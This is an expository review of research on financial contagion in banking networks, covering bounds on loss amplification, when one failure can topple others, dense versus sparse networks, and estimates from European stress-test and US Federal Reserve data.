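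Glasserman and Young do consider Pareto-like tails, but for a different question: whether a group of nodes is more likely to fail by contagion from one shock or by direct shocks to each node. When the shocks are independent, a heavy tail can make contagion more likely than direct shocks, but they show that some dependence between shocks can reverse this. Dependence cannot offset a heavy tail in the bound on expected losses, because the bound uses only each node's own shock distribution.

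Whether bank losses meet the condition is an empirical question. As evidence that they do, Glasserman and Young note that beta distributions closely approximate the loss model behind the Basel rules on bank capital. The condition holds for the beta distributions they consider most realistic, whose density falls steadily as losses grow. For these, the average excess over net worth is only slightly smaller than the average loss. But this supports applying the theorem to banks only to the extent that the regulators' model describes losses larger than a bank's net worth, which are so rare that there is little data on them.

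### Unequal risks and unequal creditors

The premise that all nodes lose the same share of their outside assets on average matters less, because the same steps give a bound without it. That bound weights each node's default probability by its expected losses instead of its outside assets. The difference can be noticeable when a small bank takes large risks. Suppose one bank holds 1 per cent of all outside assets but accounts for 20 per cent of expected losses, and fails with probability 10 per cent, while the others each fail with probability 0.9 per cent. Switching from asset weights to expected-loss weights raises the average default probability from about 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent, and the bound from 1.017 to 1.048.

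The pro rata rule is harder to replace because the ceiling on depth depends on it. If outside creditors are paid before banks, the creditor banks bear all of a small shortfall, so none of it leaves the network at that step. Take a chain of ten banks with almost no net worth, where each of the first nine owes half its debts to the next bank and the last owes only outsiders. Under the pro rata rule, no bank's depth can exceed 2. If outsiders are paid first, a small loss at the first bank passes down the whole chain undiminished and is counted ten times.

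### One highly connected node

Because β⁺ is a maximum, a single node can set it for the whole system. The figure of 0.43 is the estimate for one bank, Dexia. If a broker that owes 95 per cent of its debts to other nodes joins a system where β⁺ is 0.43, β⁺ rises to 0.95. With default probabilities of 1 per cent, the bound then rises from 1.0175 to 1.20, however small the broker is.

That increase is mostly an artefact of the method. A depth of 20 would require a loss to pass through one highly connected node after another, and here there is only one. The broker cannot owe money to itself, so a loss that leaves it must reach a node that passes on at most 43 per cent. If u is the greatest depth among the other nodes, the broker's depth is at most 1 + 0.95u. A node whose debts to the network all went to the broker would have a depth of at most 1 + 0.43 times the broker's. Together, these two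 limits cap the broker's depth at 1.95/(1 − 0.95 × 0.43), or about 3.3, and the others' at about 2.4. Using 3.3 instead of 20 lowers the bound on R from 1.20 to 1.033.

This refinement still needs no map of the network, only the two largest connectivities instead of one. It stops helping once there is a second broker of the same kind. If each of the two owes 95 per cent of its debts to the other, a loss can pass back and forth between them with only 5 per cent escaping each time, and a depth of 20 is again possible. How much of the system's losses would reach such a pair depends on how much the other nodes owe them, which cannot be worked out from connectivity figures alone.

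## When can one large failure bring down other institutions?

In 2008, governments feared that the collapse of one large firm could bring down others. A bound on expected losses is of limited help with such events because they are too rare to change the average much. The upper bound for a single shock limits total unpaid debts but does not identify the firms that fail. Glasserman and Young therefore study this case separately. They apply a shock to only one node and ask how large it must be before a chosen group of other nodes can fail as a result.

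### The smallest shock that can topple a group

Let i be the node that the shock strikes and D any group of other nodes, none of them in default beforehand. Proposition 1 states that the nodes in D can all fail only if

Xᵢ ≥ wᵢ + (1/βᵢ) Σⱼ wⱼ

where the sum runs over the nodes in D. The probability of contagion from i to the whole of D is therefore at most the probability of a loss that large, whatever the distribution of shocks.

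Glasserman and Young prove this from the shortfall equations, but conservation of losses gives a shorter proof. Together, the owners and outside creditors of all nodes lose exactly Xᵢ. Node i's owners lose wᵢ of it, and node i falls short by at least Xᵢ − wᵢ, or by more if some of the loss comes back to it through a loop. Under the pro rata rule, its outside creditors bear a share 1 − βᵢ of that shortfall, so at most βᵢ(Xᵢ − wᵢ) remains for everyone else. If every node in D fails, the owners of those nodes lose their combined net worth, so βᵢ(Xᵢ − wᵢ) must be at least that large. Rearranging gives the proposition.

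In the five-node star, the centre has net worth 10 and connectivity 2/7, and the four peripheral nodes have a combined net worth of 20. The formula gives 10 + 20 × 7/2 = 80, which matches the threshold found earlier.

Since Xᵢ cannot exceed the node's outside assets cᵢ, contagion from i to the whole of D is impossible if

Σⱼ wⱼ > βᵢ(cᵢ − wᵢ) = wᵢβᵢ(λᵢ − 1)

where λᵢ = cᵢ/wᵢ is outside leverage, the ratio of a node's outside assets to its net worth. Glasserman and Young call the right-hand side the contagion index of node i. The centre of the star has an outside leverage of 15, so its index is 10 × 2/7 × 14 = 40. That exceeds the 20 of net worth around it, and contagion is possible. If each peripheral node owed outsiders more than 5 less, their combined net worth would pass 40 and no shock to the centre could bring down all four.

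Glasserman and Young describe the index as the amount that node i borrows from other financial firms. This is correct for the centre, which owes 40 to the peripheral nodes and has no claims on them. If a node also lends within the network, its index is smaller than the amount it borrows there, because cᵢ − wᵢ equals its debts minus its claims on other nodes. In the star with a ring of 550, each peripheral node borrows 550 from a neighbour, but its index is 10/11 × 45, or about 41.

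The proposition can rule out the failure of the whole group even when some of its members would fail. Suppose one peripheral node's debt to outsiders falls by more than 20 and the other nodes don't change. The combined net worth again passes 40, so the four cannot all fail, but the other three still fail at any shock above 80. For those three alone the formula gives a threshold of 62.5, which is too low because the formula allows for the centre owing all its network debt to them.

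A sharper test uses the individual debts. In their survey, Glasserman and Young note that i's failure directly brings down j if aᵢⱼ(xᵢ − wᵢ) > wⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is the share of i's debts that it owes to j. For the centre and any peripheral node, this again gives a threshold of 80. The test leaves out losses that reach j through other nodes. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, has a related rule based only on the size of the claim. It caps a bank's exposure to any one counterparty at 25 per cent of the bank's core capital. At the time of the survey, a 15 per cent cap was under discussion for the most important global banks. Each peripheral node in the star has a claim on the centre equal to 200 per cent of its net worth. Under the 25 per cent cap, it could lend the centre no more than 1.25.

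Proposition 1 also assumes that no other node takes a loss on its own assets at the same time. If every peripheral node had already lost 4 of its 5 units of net worth that way, a shock of 24 to the centre would be enough to make them all fail.

### Contagion compared with coincidence

How much comfort to take from a threshold of 80 depends on how often shocks of that size occur. Glasserman and Young compare contagion with another way in which the same nodes could fail, where each suffers a loss on its own outside assets and the network plays no part. They call contagion from i to D weak if the nodes are more likely to fail through independent direct shocks than through contagion from i. By Proposition 1, it is enough to show that

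P(Xᵢ ≥ wᵢ + (1/βᵢ) Σⱼ wⱼ) ≤ P(Xᵢ > wᵢ) × Πⱼ P(Xⱼ > wⱼ)

The right-hand side is the probability that i and every node in D fail directly. It multiplies the individual probabilities because the shocks are independent. Real losses tend to occur together, which makes joint direct failure more likely, so assuming independence makes it harder for contagion to count as weak.

Weak contagion is a demanding standard. If two banks each have a 1 per cent chance of failing directly, and these failures are independent, both fail directly once in 10,000 cases. Contagion from the first to the second is then weak only if at most one in a hundred failures of the first brings down the second.

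A chain of three firms in the survey shows why contagion often meets this standard. Mortgage company A has outside assets of 100 and owes 95 to bank B, so its net worth is 5. Bank B also has a net worth of 5 and owes a third of its debts to bank C, whose net worth is 1. Losses follow a simple beta distribution, in which a firm with outside assets c loses more than x with probability (1 − x/c)^q, and a higher q means safer assets. A fails with probability 0.95^q. It brings down B too if it loses more than 10, which has probability 0.90^q. For any q, that is smaller than 0.9025^q, the square of A's default probability. If A fails with probability 1 per cent, the probability that it also brings down B is about 0.008 per cent. Only a third of B's shortfall reaches C, so A must lose 13 to bring down C as well, and the probability of that is about 0.0004 per cent.

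Theorem 1 generalises the comparison. It assumes that each node loses an independent random share of its outside assets, drawn from the same beta distribution. The distribution can be uniform, can fall or rise steadily, or can have a single peak. Contagion from i to D is then weak if

λ̃ w̄ ≥ wᵢβᵢ(λᵢ − 1)

Here w̄ is the average net worth of the nodes in D, and λ̃ is the harmonic mean of their outside leverage, meaning the reciprocal of the average of 1/λⱼ. The product on the left equals Σwⱼ / Σ(wⱼ/cⱼ), which is an average of the outside assets of the nodes in D, weighted by each node's ratio of net worth to outside assets. Contagion is therefore weak whenever this average is at least as large as the source's contagion index.

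In the star, every peripheral node has outside assets of 50, more than the centre's contagion index of 40, so contagion is weak. Glasserman and Young give 20 and 16 for the two sides of this comparison. Those values do not follow from their formula, but they lead to the same conclusion.

The proof is short when losses are uniform. The left-hand side of the comparison becomes 1 − wᵢ/cᵢ − Σwⱼ/(βᵢcᵢ), and the right-hand side is (1 − wᵢ/cᵢ) Π(1 − wⱼ/cⱼ). A product of terms 1 − θⱼ, with each θⱼ between 0 and 1, is never smaller than 1 − Σθⱼ. So the comparison holds if

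Σⱼ wⱼ ≥ βᵢ(cᵢ − wᵢ) Σⱼ wⱼ/cⱼ

which is the test in Theorem 1. For the distribution used in the chain of three firms, one raises both sides of the comparison to the power q. The other beta distributions need one more inequality, which Glasserman and Young take from the literature on insurance risk.

In the star, contagion occurs if the centre loses more than 80 of its 150, which has probability (7/15)^q. The probability that all five nodes fail directly is about 0.61^q. At q = 10, where the average loss is 9 per cent of outside assets, the probability of contagion is 0.05 per cent and that of direct failure of all five is 0.7 per cent.

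If all nodes have the same outside assets c, the test becomes c ≥ βᵢ(c − wᵢ), which always holds because βᵢ is at most 1. Contagion is therefore weak from any node to any group, whatever the pattern of debts.

### What makes contagion strong

Contagion can become more likely than coincidence only if nodes differ in size. Suppose every item on the centre's balance sheet doubles, while the peripheral nodes keep outside assets of 50 and net worth of 5. The centre then has outside assets of 300, net worth of 20 and a debt of 20 to each peripheral node. Its index doubles to 80, well above 50. It now topples the others once it loses more than 90, which is 30 per cent of its outside assets instead of 53 per cent. The probability of contagion rises to 0.70^q, while that of coincidence stays at 0.61^q. At q = 10 these probabilities are 2.8 and 0.7 per cent, so contagion is four times as likely as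 coincidence.

Contagion can still be weak when the test fails, because the test is a sufficient condition for weakness but not a necessary one. In this example, the test fails once the centre exceeds 1.25 times its original size, but the probabilities do not cross until it reaches about 1.45 times.

Connectivity has a similar effect because it multiplies the source's size. With a connectivity of 2/7, the centre can fail the test only if its outside assets are more than 3.5 times the average among the nodes it threatens. With a connectivity of 0.9, a little over 1.1 times is enough.

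Higher leverage makes a node much more contagious when the borrowed money makes it bigger. The index equals βᵢ(cᵢ − wᵢ), so once a node's net worth is a small part of its outside assets, reducing that net worth further hardly changes the index. Halving the centre's net worth from 10 to 5, with its assets and connectivity unchanged, raises its index only from 40 to about 41. If the centre instead kept its net worth of 10 and borrowed to double its outside assets to 300, the index would rise to about 83. Higher leverage also makes the node's own failure more likely, which the index does not measure.

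The most dangerous source of contagion is therefore a node that has many more outside assets than its neighbours and bought them mostly with borrowed money, much of it from other nodes.

Weak contagion does not mean that a network is safe. If each peripheral node in the original star had a net worth of 2.5 instead of 5, a shock of 45 to the centre, rather than 80, would exhaust all their buffers. Yet the test would still give 50 against 40, because thinner buffers also make direct failure more likely. Greater leverage among the threatened nodes can turn strong contagion into weak contagion, because those nodes then fail more often from direct shocks. The comparison also leaves out cases where a bank could survive either its own loss or another bank's default, but not both. Glasserman and Young's bound on expected losses includes those cases because it allows shocks to hit every node at once.

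### When very large losses are common

Under a beta distribution, a node has zero probability of losing all its assets outside the network. Theorem 2 allows a positive probability of total loss by letting the underlying shock be any size and capping the resulting loss at the node's outside assets. The underlying shocks, as shares of outside assets, are independent and identically distributed. Their distribution has an increasing failure rate, the condition also used for the bound on expected losses. Contagion is then weak if the average of outside assets in D, computed as in Theorem 1, exceeds βᵢcᵢ, a slightly stricter condition than before. The star meets this condition because 50 exceeds 42.9.

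With an increasing failure rate, a node that has already lost a share s of its assets is no more likely to lose a further share t than a node with no losses is to lose t. It follows that one node is no more likely to lose the sum of several shares than several nodes are to lose one share each. In the star, the five nodes' buffers, as shares of their outside assets, add up to 1/15 + 4 × 1/10, or about 47 per cent. Contagion requires the centre to lose 53 per cent of its outside assets, so it is less likely than all five nodes failing separately.

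Exponential losses are again the borderline case. Suppose all nodes have equal outside assets and the source owes money only to other nodes. The upper limit on the probability of contagion then equals the probability of coincidence, because one exponential loss exceeds w₁ + w₂ with the same probability as two independent ones exceed w₁ and w₂ respectively. If outsiders bear part of the shortfall, the limit on contagion falls below the probability of coincidence. For example, if the nodes in the star had independent exponential losses averaging 10 each, contagion would require a loss above 80 at the centre, which has a probability of 0.03 per cent. Direct failure of all five nodes would require losses above 10 at the centre and above 5 at each of the others, which has a probability of 5 per cent.

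When losses have heavy tails, equal size no longer guarantees weak contagion, because contagion can be more likely than independent failure. Suppose two banks of equal size each have a net worth of 90, and losses follow the Pareto distribution used earlier, so that each bank fails directly with probability 1 per cent. Both fail independently with probability 0.01 per cent. If the first bank owes all its debts to the second, a loss of at least 180 at the first bank brings down both, which has probability 0.28 per cent. If it owes the second bank only 2/7 of its debts, the loss must be at least 405, which has probability 0.06 per cent, so contagion is still about six times as likely as independent failure of both banks.

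Proposition 2 makes this precise for squared Student t shocks, an example of heavy-tailed shocks. If the shocks are independent and the buffers are large enough, one node losing the sum of all the buffers is at least as likely as every node losing its own buffer to its own shock. In the second part of the proposition, the shocks share a common random scale, so large losses tend to occur together even though the underlying t variables are uncorrelated. Then, for buffers of any size, every node failing from its own shock is at least as likely as one node losing the sum of all the buffers.

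In the extreme case where the two banks always suffer the same loss, they would fail together 1 per cent of the time. A loss at one bank large enough to bring down both would occur 0.28 per cent of the time. Contagion is weak here because the shared loss is the more likely cause of a joint failure. Weak contagion therefore does not mean that the risk of joint failure is low.

### Dense links and large shocks

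Proposition 1 holds for every pattern of debts, so it cannot show which patterns are safer. Acemoglu and colleagues study that question with banks that are identical except in how they spread their lending. In their main case, a shock hits one bank.

Each bank normally earns a on its investments and owes v to outside creditors, such as depositors, workers and the tax authorities. It also owes other banks y in total and is owed y by them, so its buffer is a − v. A failing bank must pay its outside creditors in full before other banks receive anything. Each bank also has a long-term project, which it must abandon for almost nothing if it defaults. Because the total surplus then depends on the number of defaults, Acemoglu and colleagues judge a network by that number.

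"Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks" compares a ring, in which each bank borrows from a single other bank, with a complete network, in which each borrows equally from all the others. The result depends on whether the shock exceeds a threshold of n(a − v), the combined buffers of all n banks. Below the threshold, the ring is the most fragile network and the complete network the most stable, provided that debts between banks are large enough for contagion to occur. Above it, every bank fails in both networks, and the safest networks are those divided into groups of banks with little or no debt between the groups.

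Suppose there are five banks that each earn 100, owe 90 to outsiders and owe 100 to other banks. Each has a buffer of 10, so the threshold, the sum of the buffers, is 50. A shock of 45 leaves the first bank 35 short. In the ring, its one creditor absorbs 10 and passes on 25. The next two banks pass on 15 and 5, and the fifth bank survives. In the complete network, the other four banks split the 35 equally, and each can absorb its loss of 8.75.

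A shock of 60 is more than all five buffers can absorb. The first bank's creditors fail and pay less to one another and to the first bank. The losses circulate until the first bank can no longer pay its outside creditors in full, and those outside creditors bear the remaining 10.

| Five banks, each with a buffer of 10 | Defaults, shock of 45 | Loss to outside creditors | Defaults, shock of 60 | Loss to outside creditors |
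|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 4 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Complete network | 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Separate pair and trio, shock in the pair | 2 | 25 | 2 | 40 |
| Separate pair and trio, shock in the trio | 3 | 15 | 3 | 30 |

Acemoglu and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that a loss can fall on the buffers of other banks or on outside creditors. Dense links use more of the buffers, which is enough to absorb a small shock. Separate groups leave some buffers unused and push the loss onto outside creditors sooner, which limits the number of failures when the shock is too large for the buffers to absorb. In the table, outside creditors lose 30 or 40 from a shock of 60 when banks are in separate groups, compared with 10 in the dense network. A regulator who cared only about depositors would therefore prefer the dense network even for a large shock.

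Which banks fail after a large shock to one of them depends on their harmonic distance from the shocked bank, a measure used by Acemoglu and colleagues. It is the average number of steps needed to reach the shocked bank when each step goes from a bank to one of its debtors, chosen with probability proportional to how much each owes it. In the example, once the shocked bank pays the other banks nothing, each of the others can pay 10 times its distance toward its debts to other banks. The four other banks in the ring have distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so they pay 10, 20, 30 and 40 of the 100 they each owe. In the complete network, all four are at distance 4 and pay 40. A bank in a separate group has no chain of debts linking it to the shocked bank, so it loses nothing.

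Spreading lending more evenly does not always help, even below the threshold. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example in which banks stand in a circle and each borrows from its two neighbours. Suppose each bank has a buffer of 10 and one suffers a shock of 31. If it owes its neighbours equal amounts, both end up 1 short and fail. If it owes one of them 55 per cent and the other 45 per cent, and the other banks split their debts the same way around the circle, only the first neighbour fails.

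When p banks suffer equal shocks, the threshold for each shock is n(a − v)/p, so two shocks of more than 25 each are as bad for the five banks as one of more than 50. When there are several such shocks above the threshold, a ring can be safer than a complete network if debts between banks are moderate, because affected banks that are close together in the ring pass more of their losses to their own outside creditors.

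### Whether the two results conflict

Acemoglu and colleagues take the shock as given and ask which network withstands it best, while Glasserman and Young ask how likely such a shock is and how much damage it could do in the worst network. The two sets of results answer different questions and are compatible.

If outside creditors are ranked first, the connectivity βᵢ is in effect 1 for a small shortfall, so Proposition 1 requires a shock of wᵢ + Σⱼwⱼ. For n equal banks this is n(a − v), the threshold of Acemoglu and colleagues. If all creditors rank equally, the connectivity of the five banks in the example is 100/190, and the required shock rises from 50 to 86. A shock of 60 would then cause one default instead of five in the complete network, and two instead of five in the ring.

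The choice of ranking thus matters a great deal. Acemoglu and colleagues remark that Glasserman and Young's model, with no senior outside claims, implicitly limits the size of shocks and so the extent of contagion. In the five-bank example, though, a shock can reach 100 under either ranking, and the results differ because outsiders start to share the loss sooner under one ranking than the other. Glasserman and Young object that debts cannot be ranked by type of lender, because households, companies and financial firms all hold both bank deposits and bank debt. Real banks have some debts that rank ahead of loans from other banks and some that rank equally with them, so the true threshold probably lies between the thresholds for the two rankings.

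Even with the ranking that favours contagion, the five equal banks pass Glasserman and Young's test. With the beta distribution used earlier, one bank loses more than 50 with probability 0.5^q, while all five fail directly with probability 0.59^q. The collapse that Acemoglu and colleagues describe is possible, but under these assumptions it is less likely than all five banks failing independently.

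They also agree that the system becomes more fragile when banks lend more to one another, as distinct from spreading their lending more widely. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that increasing all debts between banks by the same factor has this effect, whatever the network's shape. With outside debts fixed, the increase also raises every βᵢ in Glasserman and Young's formulas. Those formulas don't include the density of links, so their results neither support nor contradict the claim that dense networks are safer against small shocks.

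Both analyses also depend on differences in bank size. Among equal banks with buffers of 10 per cent of earnings, a single shock can exceed the combined buffers only if there are fewer than ten banks, because a bank cannot lose more than it earns. A larger system reaches the threshold only if several banks suffer shocks at once or one bank is much bigger than the rest. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their result to systems with one much bigger bank. If one of the five banks were four times the size of each of the others, a shock to it would reach the threshold at 20 per cent of its normal earnings, compared with 50 per cent when all five are equal.

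Their warning about regulation follows from the reversal. A limit on what one bank may lend to another forces banks to spread their lending, which helps against small shocks but, they argue, may be counterproductive against large ones. The warning applies to limits loose enough to leave total lending large. Under a tighter cap of 25 per cent of net worth, each bank in the five-bank example could lend only 2.5 to each of the other four. A shock of 60 would then cost every creditor bank 2.5, and none of them would fail.

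## How much amplification does the bound allow in real banking data?

Anyone with suitable balance sheets can calculate the bound on the amplification ratio. Glasserman and Young calculated a limit of 1.75 per cent, using connectivity taken from data on large European banks. Duarte and Jones applied the same formula to American firms and got a limit of 25 per cent for early 2009.

### European banks at the end of 2010

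In 2011 the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, published stress-test results for 90 banks in 21 countries. The results include each bank's total assets, its equity and its total claims on other banks anywhere in the world. Glasserman and Young treated those claims as assets inside the network, everything else as outside assets, and equity as net worth. They dropped the ten smallest banks, some of which had problematic data, and any country with only one participating bank, leaving 76 banks.

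The results did not include how much each bank owed to other banks, which β measures, so Glasserman and Young assumed that every bank owed other banks exactly as much as they owed it. Total claims and debts between banks must match in a closed system, but they need not match for each bank. The assumption therefore overestimates β for a bank that lends its depositors' money to other banks and underestimates it for a bank that relies on borrowing from other banks.

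Among the 50 largest banks, outside assets averaged 24.9 times net worth and β averaged 14.9 per cent. The product β(λ − 1), which is the contagion index divided by the bank's own net worth, averaged 3.2. If a typical bank failed, it therefore could not bankrupt a group of banks whose combined net worth was more than 3.2 times its own, unless losses also spread in some other way.

Dexia has the largest β, at 43.0 per cent (€228 billion of claims on other banks divided by €531 billion of total debts). Germany's DZ Bank also has a β of 43.0 per cent, so leaving out Dexia would not lower the bound. The figure of 1.75 per cent assumes a default probability of 1 per cent, which Glasserman and Young did not estimate from the stress test.

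They then tested whether a shock to each of the five largest banks could make two others fail, using nearly fifty pairs of neighbours from a list of banks ordered by size. The first column of figures below is the contagion index, calculated from the published balance sheets.

| Source of the shock | Contagion index (€bn) | Pairs it cannot topple | Pairs that fail the test for weak contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
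| BNP Paribas | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Deutsche Bank | 174 | 0 | 19 |
| HSBC | 186 | 0 | 20 |
| Barclays | 52 | 10 | 0 |
| Crédit Agricole | 79 | 3 | 0 |

BNP Paribas was the largest of the five banks, but its index was half Deutsche Bank's because 4.6 per cent of its debts were to other banks, compared with 10.4 per cent for Deutsche Bank. The pairs that BNP Paribas could not cause to fail include Deutsche Bank and HSBC, and HSBC and Barclays.

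The formula does not rule out the failure of any pair of banks after a loss at Deutsche Bank, but for some pairs the loss would have to be very large. For HSBC and Barclays to fail, Deutsche Bank would have to lose about €1.3 trillion, or 77 per cent of its outside assets. EFG Eurobank and Espírito Santo, the two banks at the bottom of the list, could fail after a loss of €115 billion, or 6.7 per cent.

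Glasserman and Young also compared the probabilities of independent failure and contagion. If losses are uniformly distributed, Deutsche Bank, Crédit Agricole and Santander are 1.98 times as likely to fail independently as through contagion from Deutsche Bank. For the two smallest banks, the ratio is 0.94. A more realistic beta distribution, with q at about 20, raises each ratio to the power of 20. The first ratio then exceeds 800,000, which would support their argument. But the second falls to about 0.3, so contagion from Deutsche Bank to the two smallest banks could be three times as likely as independent failure.

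The pattern is the same within countries. No bank's failure is more likely than independent shocks to cause the next two largest banks in its country to fail. But some large banks in Germany, Spain and Denmark fail the test when the targets are the two smallest banks.

These conclusions are not very sensitive to the guess about β. For BNP Paribas to fail the test against Deutsche Bank and HSBC, its β would have to be about 86 per cent instead of 4.6 per cent. For pairs with ratios close to 1, a small change in β could reverse the result.

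### American firms from 2002 to 2016

Duarte and Jones's study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, revised in 2019, covers every quarter from 2002 to 2016. Its network includes bank holding companies (firms that own banks), broker-dealers, insurers, property investment trusts and other financial firms. The study treats foreign financial firms as outsiders.

Bank holding companies report their balance sheets to the Federal Reserve line by line. Duarte and Jones classified the debts and claims on each line as inside or outside the network, and split doubtful lines equally between the two. They treated insured deposits as debts to outsiders and all uninsured deposits as debts to other financial firms. They lacked such detail for most insurers and broker-dealers, so they combined those firms into one node per sector.

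The default probabilities come from Moody's Analytics, which uses share prices and a long record of past defaults to estimate each firm's chance of defaulting within a year. It counts a government rescue as a default if the firm would otherwise have failed. Like observed default rates, these estimates include failures caused by contagion, so they are conservative.

Duarte and Jones call the result the Network Vulnerability Index. It is the bound minus 1, the most that links can add to expected losses as a share of the initial losses:

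index = average default probability × 1/(1 − β⁺)

They call the second factor the connectivity multiplier.

| Period | Upper limit on what links add to expected losses |
|---|---|
| 2002 to mid-2007 | close to zero |
| Fourth quarter of 2008 | 11.4% |
| First quarter of 2009 | 25% |
| Second quarter of 2009 | 23% |
| Fourth quarter of 2009 | 12.5% |
| 2010 to 2012 | mostly 5–10% |
| 2015 | back to the pre-crisis level |

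Before the crisis, default probabilities were tiny and the multiplier fell gradually by about 10 per cent. In 2008 default probabilities jumped, but firms also cut their exposure to one another, and the multiplier fell by as much in that year as in the previous six. In early 2009 default probabilities and the multiplier both rose.

The multiplier rose partly because Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley changed their legal status to bank holding companies. This brought them into the group from which Duarte and Jones take β⁺, where they replaced JPMorgan Chase as the most connected firms. Before that, the network included them only as part of the broker-dealer node, whose β Duarte and Jones did not use.

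The theorem requires the largest β of any node, but Duarte and Jones consider only the 20 largest bank holding companies. This leaves out Investors Financial Services, a small firm that owed more than 95 per cent of its debts to other financial firms until State Street bought it in 2007. Including it would raise the multiplier to at least 20, and one small balance sheet would drive the whole index. Leaving it out is sensible, but it means that the published index is not strictly an upper bound. Under the refinement that uses the two largest connectivities, if no other firm's β exceeded 0.70, no node's depth could exceed 5.8 with the firm included, compared with 3.3 without it.

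The index gave no warning of the crisis, and Duarte and Jones conclude that fragility did not build up beforehand. That conclusion depends on default probabilities that turned out to be far too low, even in a version that Moody's had revised upwards with hindsight. When they recalculated the index with a default probability of 6 per cent in every quarter, close to the crisis peak for bank holding companies, it stayed high throughout. Their multiplier always lay between 2 and 3.5, so the index would have been between 12 and 21 per cent even in 2005. If the network's members had been as weak in the boom as in the crash, it could have amplified losses nearly as much.

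### Why the two estimates differ

The American limit for early 2009 is about 14 times the European one. The American multiplier is at most 3.5 and the European one is 1.75, so connectivity explains a factor of 2 at most. The rest comes from default probabilities, which Duarte and Jones also name as the main reason. With a multiplier of at most 3.5, an index of 25 per cent implies an average default probability of at least 7 per cent, whereas Glasserman and Young assumed 1 per cent for European banks. At 7 per cent, the European limit would have been about 12 per cent.

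The connectivity estimates differ partly because the two studies count different things. Glasserman and Young cite aggregate Federal Reserve figures showing that American commercial banks owe about 3 per cent of their debts to other banks. Duarte and Jones, using data for the end of 2016, count 48 per cent of bank holding companies' debts as owed to other financial firms. Uninsured deposits make up 55 per cent of that amount, or about a quarter of all the companies' debts. Many of these deposits belong to ordinary companies, and Duarte and Jones concede that counting them as debts to financial firms is unrealistic for most banks.

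Silicon Valley Bank shows how much this can distort β. Duarte and Jones found that its parent had the highest β of any bank holding company in many quarters, although the bank's depositors were largely technology start-ups rather than financial firms.

The choice matters less for the index. Counting only 20 per cent of uninsured deposits as debts inside the network changes the index noticeably in the second half of 2008 but has little effect otherwise. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley determined β⁺ from 2009 onwards, and they probably relied less on deposits than ordinary banks.

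Changing how broker-dealers are treated has a larger effect. *How Large Are Default Spillovers in the U.S. Financial System?* (2019), a post by Duarte, Jones and Francisco Ruela on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, combines the ten largest broker-dealers into one node and allows that node to set β⁺. This puts the peak at 40 per cent.

### The worst network and the best

Duarte and Jones point out that the true amplification could be anywhere between zero and the limit of 25 or 40 per cent. Their conclusion that spillovers "were important in 2008-2012" is therefore stronger than the index can support.

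To narrow the range, they looked for the networks with the largest and smallest expected spillovers that fit the balance sheets of ten large firms, including Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, AIG and Lehman Brothers. Each balance sheet fixes a firm's total claims on other firms and its total debts to them, but many different sets of bilateral debts fit those totals.

Links add 2.5 per cent to expected losses in the worst network and 0.2 per cent in the best. The worst network has more links, and AIG, JPMorgan Chase and especially Lehman have large exposures to Citigroup's bank in it. The blog post dates the example to the third quarter of 2008, but the later slides date it to the fourth. The third is more likely because Lehman filed for bankruptcy in September.

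Even the worst case is far below the 11.4 per cent that the bound allowed for the whole system at the end of 2008. The two figures cover different sets of firms, so the gap does not measure exactly how loose the bound is. The bound is certainly somewhat loose, though, because the proof makes simplifications. The sharper version of the theorem, which multiplies the index by β⁺, would lower the peak of 25 per cent to below 18 per cent.

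The slides measure amplification with the larger of the two loss counts described earlier. The choice matters little for averages, because the extra loss in the numerator is the same under both counts and the denominators differ only by the expected shortfall without links, which is small when defaults are rare.

The twelvefold difference between the best and worst networks shows what a supervisor would gain from data on bilateral debts. But for these ten firms, even the worst network adds little to expected losses.

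### The worst shock for a known network

Calafiore, Della Rossa and Proskurnikov (2026), in *Worst-Case Contagion in Financial Networks*, assume that the supervisor knows the debts between banks and which assets each bank holds, but not how likely different price movements are. For a given size of price movement, they look for the combination of prices that leaves the most debt between banks unpaid.

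For example, suppose bank A owes 40 to bank B, and B owes 40 to bank C. After paying outside creditors, who come first in this model, A has 45 left to pay B, and B has 10 plus whatever A pays it. A holds 100 of one asset and B holds 50 of another. The two asset prices can fall by at most ε in total.

Up to ε = 5 per cent, no combination of falls causes a default. Calafiore and colleagues call this limit the default-resilience margin. Beyond it, the worst case is a fall entirely in A's asset. Each further percentage point adds 1 to unpaid debts until B fails too, at 15 per cent, and 2 after that. At 45 per cent, A pays B nothing and unpaid debts reach 70. Beyond that point, falls in A's asset hurt only A's outside creditors, so the worst additional shock hits B's asset and adds 0.5 per point.

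Calafiore and colleagues prove that, in general, the curve of worst-case losses consists of straight segments that get steeper up to the point where some bank may be unable to pay even its outside creditors. Each kink marks a change in the most damaging price movement or in the set of defaulting banks. Past that point, worst-case losses still never fall as ε grows, but the curve can flatten, as in the example, or jump upwards.

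Up to the same shock size, linear programming finds the worst case exactly. Calculating that size takes one linear program for each corner of the set of allowed price movements. With ten assets, there are 20 corners if the limit applies to the total size of the movements and 1,024 if it applies to each price separately. For larger shocks, the calculation needs a yes-or-no variable for each bank to record whether it can pay anything at all. Small networks can be solved by checking every combination of values for these variables. For larger networks, the method gives a lower and an upper limit on the worst loss.

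The result is an amount of unpaid debt for one shock, so it cannot be compared with an amplification ratio of 1.0175 or 1.25. Calculating it also requires the bilateral data that Glasserman and Young aimed to avoid using.

### Leverage and connectivity since the crisis

American bank holding companies strengthened their capital after 2012. At the end of 2016 the four largest had outside assets of 5.7 to 8.0 times their net worth, about a quarter of the European average in 2010. Their connectivity was 45 to 54 per cent on Duarte and Jones's definition, about three times the European average. These two differences nearly cancel, so β(λ − 1) was between 2.3 and 3.1, compared with 3.2 for Europe.

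The highest connectivity (β) in the system fell after 2014, but the β of the four largest banks had returned to its pre-crisis level by the end of 2016. In their 2020 slides, Duarte and Jones describe connectivity as low among broker-dealers and large bank holding companies but rising in other parts of the financial system. Their series ends in 2016, so it does not show whether that rise continued.

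More recent official work in Europe covers more sources of loss. *Integrating contagion risk into the 2025 EU-wide stress test* (Grassi, Kosiahn and colleagues, 2025) adds amplification between banks and non-banks to the regulator's exercise. In *Discussion of "Extending bank stress test results for macroprudential purposes"*, International Monetary Fund economist Valderrama (2026) says such extensions now include forced sales, defaults by members of clearing houses, correlated defaults, and balance sheets that change during the crisis. An estimate that combines these channels can exceed Glasserman and Young's limit without contradicting their theorem, which covers only losses from unpaid debts.

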